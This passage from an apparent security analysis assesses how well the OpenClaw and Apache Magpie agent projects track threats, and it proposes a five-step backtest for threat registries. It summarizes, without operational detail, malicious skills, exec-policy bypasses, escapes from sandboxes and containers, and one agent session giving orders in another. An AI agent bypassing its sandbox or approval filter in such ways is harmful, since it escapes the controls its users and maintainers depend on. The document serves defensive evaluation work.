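On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were using another Langflow flaw that let them run code without logging in. Three days later, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that the flaws CISA had added to its list included ones in LiteLLM, which connects applications to model providers, and Kestra, which automates workflows. Both programs support AI systems but aren't agent frameworks in the same sense as OpenClaw.

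OpenClaw itself seems to be absent from CISA's list. Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* tracker has 401 OpenClaw CVE records, with none marked as being on CISA's list and 11 marked as having a public exploit. This is weak evidence because the tracker is undated and could be out of date. Absence from the list is also no evidence about malicious skills, since CISA lists only flaws with CVE numbers.

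CISA also records what it knows about the exploitation of individual flaws. GCVE shows CISA's assessment as "none" for one bypass of OpenClaw's exec policy and "poc" (a proof of concept exists) for a flaw that could expose files. CISA assessed the bypass on the day its CVE record appeared, so "none" meant only that CISA knew of no attack or demonstration at that point.

The confirmed attacks suggest that malicious skills deserve their Critical rating in OpenClaw's matrix, and that exposed services deserve more attention than the matrix gives them. The Langflow attacks began with a service that strangers could reach, but the closest threat in OpenClaw's registry, the discovery of exposed gateways, has no rating.

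### How soon the lists recorded them

MITRE recorded the early attacks on OpenClaw quickly, publishing its report 6 to 15 days after the four demonstrations it covered. OpenClaw's maintainers published their entry on malicious skills 13 days after the poisoned-skill demonstration of 26 January. Because that attack was already public, the entry is better evidence that the maintainers keep good records than that they can anticipate attacks.

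The maintainers have been much slower to add new lessons to existing entries. MITRE described the one-click attack of 1 February within eight days, but the registry's entry on configuration tampering still didn't reflect it in late November, more than nine months later. The maintainers could have caught the omission by checking each new case study of their own software against the registry.

Even a quickly updated registry may be too slow to warn the first victims. The CVE record for the Langflow flaw links to a report by the security company Sysdig on how attackers compromised Langflow systems in 20 hours. Owners facing such an attack need an update or a defense that is already in place. A registry can help beforehand by identifying which defense to build.

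### How Magpie tested its own threat model

Apache Magpie's maintainers instead backtested their draft threat model on about 40 past items. They compared the draft's verdict on each item with what the project had done. If the project had fixed a problem that the draft would have dismissed, the draft was wrong.

The draft made that mistake three times. Its exclusions for development tools, shell-command rules and limits on individual callers were too broad, and the maintainers then narrowed them. All three reports were about ways around the sandbox or the rules outside it, the protections that matter most if an attacker has steered the model.

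The test also exposed five problems that no promise in the draft covered. For example, a badly formed marker in a comment could crash a dashboard, and every project that adopted Magpie received network permissions meant only for Apache projects. These reports wouldn't have been dismissed under the draft, because anything without a match goes to a person. In November the maintainers added a promise for each. Altogether, the draft needed changes for eight of about 40 items.

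The final version gave these results, among others:

| Past items | Result |
|---|---|
| Six gaps in how agent-guard reads commands | Valid |
| Five ways for the agent to reach credentials or secret settings | Valid, or valid as hardening |
| Four cases of confidential security wording in public places | Valid, or valid as hardening |
| One access token sent on to another site | Valid |
| One request about models that refuse to analyse security problems | Outside the model |
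| Several process and documentation items | Not findings |
| One scanner alert | Undecided |

The maintainers report that the final version of the threat model dismisses none of the problems the project had fixed. But they had changed the model until it handled those problems correctly, so a perfect score on them was almost guaranteed. The eight changes are better evidence of the test's value than the final score is. New reports would give a fairer measure of how well the revised version works.

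The test missed two other faults. A reviewer noticed that one disclaimer was broad enough to cover the barrier between different projects' containers, and that a rule about faulty dependencies could excuse a failure of Magpie's own containment. Apparently no past item had involved either problem, so finding them took a careful reading.

The test is also one-sided, because most of the items were real problems and only a few were things the project should reject. A threat model that accepted every report would have passed the maintainers' main check. To find out whether their threat model saves volunteers' time, the maintainers would need to include about as many mistaken reports as real ones.

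Magpie's maintainers wrote the threat model, chose the items and judged the results themselves. They describe the sorting as "blind" but don't explain who did it or what that person couldn't see. They published each item's number and the promise it matched, so an outsider could repeat much of the work. OpenClaw has published no comparable test, though it has hundreds of advisories it could test against.

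### A test that a volunteer project can repeat

A small project can combine the two approaches by matching reports to threats, as in the OpenClaw estimate, and checking for wrongly dismissed reports, as Magpie did. It should use only reports that arrived after the registry version it is testing.

Zhang and colleagues used 229 older advisories to write rules for finding flaws in OpenClaw's code, then tested the rules on 217 newer ones. One scanning tool detected 66.8% of the newer flaws with these rules and 21.7% with its standard rules. Another detected 75.1% and 13.8%, respectively. The results for older and newer flaws differed by less than four percentage points. OpenClaw's new flaws evidently resembled its old ones, so a registry revised after the first few months of advisories would probably have covered many of the flaws reported later.

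The test has five steps:

1. **Fix the version.** Record the exact state of the registry and the date. Nobody may edit that copy during the test.
2. **Collect 30 later reports.** Take them in order of date from at least two kinds of record, such as advisories and user issues. Include rejected reports. A project with too few can borrow some from a similar framework.
3. **Group them by cause.** Thirteen adapters with the same identity mistake count as one cause, with the number 13 beside it.
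4. **Have two people judge each cause separately.** At least one should not have worked on the registry. They compare answers only at the end and publish how often they disagreed.
5. **Publish every answer.** Readers can then challenge a match without repeating the whole test.

For each cause, the two people answer four questions. Does an entry describe both the attacker's route and the harm? Did a listed mitigation that was on by default prevent or limit the harm? Did the entry's rating give it a suitable priority? Would the project's scope rules have excluded a valid report?

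Five cases from OpenClaw show how the first two questions can have different answers:

| Case | Entry in the February registry | Did a listed mitigation help? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger used a permitted person's display name | Sender spoofing | No, the flaw was in the permitted list |
| The exec policy misread a command | Approval bypass | No, the flaw was in the filter |
| A fake finance skill sent users to malware | Malicious skills | No, the malware was on another site |
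| Container settings undid the isolation | None | No |
| One session gave orders in another | None | No |

The registry has an entry for three of the five cases, so it covers 60% of this set, but the listed mitigations helped in none. The cases were chosen to illustrate the method, so neither figure is an estimate for OpenClaw as a whole.

A low score on the second question is partly inevitable. When a mitigation stops an attack completely, often nobody reports it, so the reports mostly describe mitigations that failed. The useful cases are those in which one mitigation failed and another limited the damage. The project also needs attack tests to measure how often a mitigation succeeds.

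Thirty reports give only a rough estimate of coverage. For a random sample of n causes with coverage p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 30 separate causes and coverage of 50%, the margin is 18 percentage points either way. It is wider if some reports share a cause, because n is then smaller. A rise from 50% to 60% between two tests could easily be due to chance.

The individual misses are useful even in a small sample. If a cause has no entry, someone should write one or explain why it doesn't belong. If the listed mitigation failed, the entry should record how. If a scope rule would have closed a valid report, the maintainers should narrow the rule and run the older reports through it again. They can then freeze the new version of the registry and wait for the next 30 reports.
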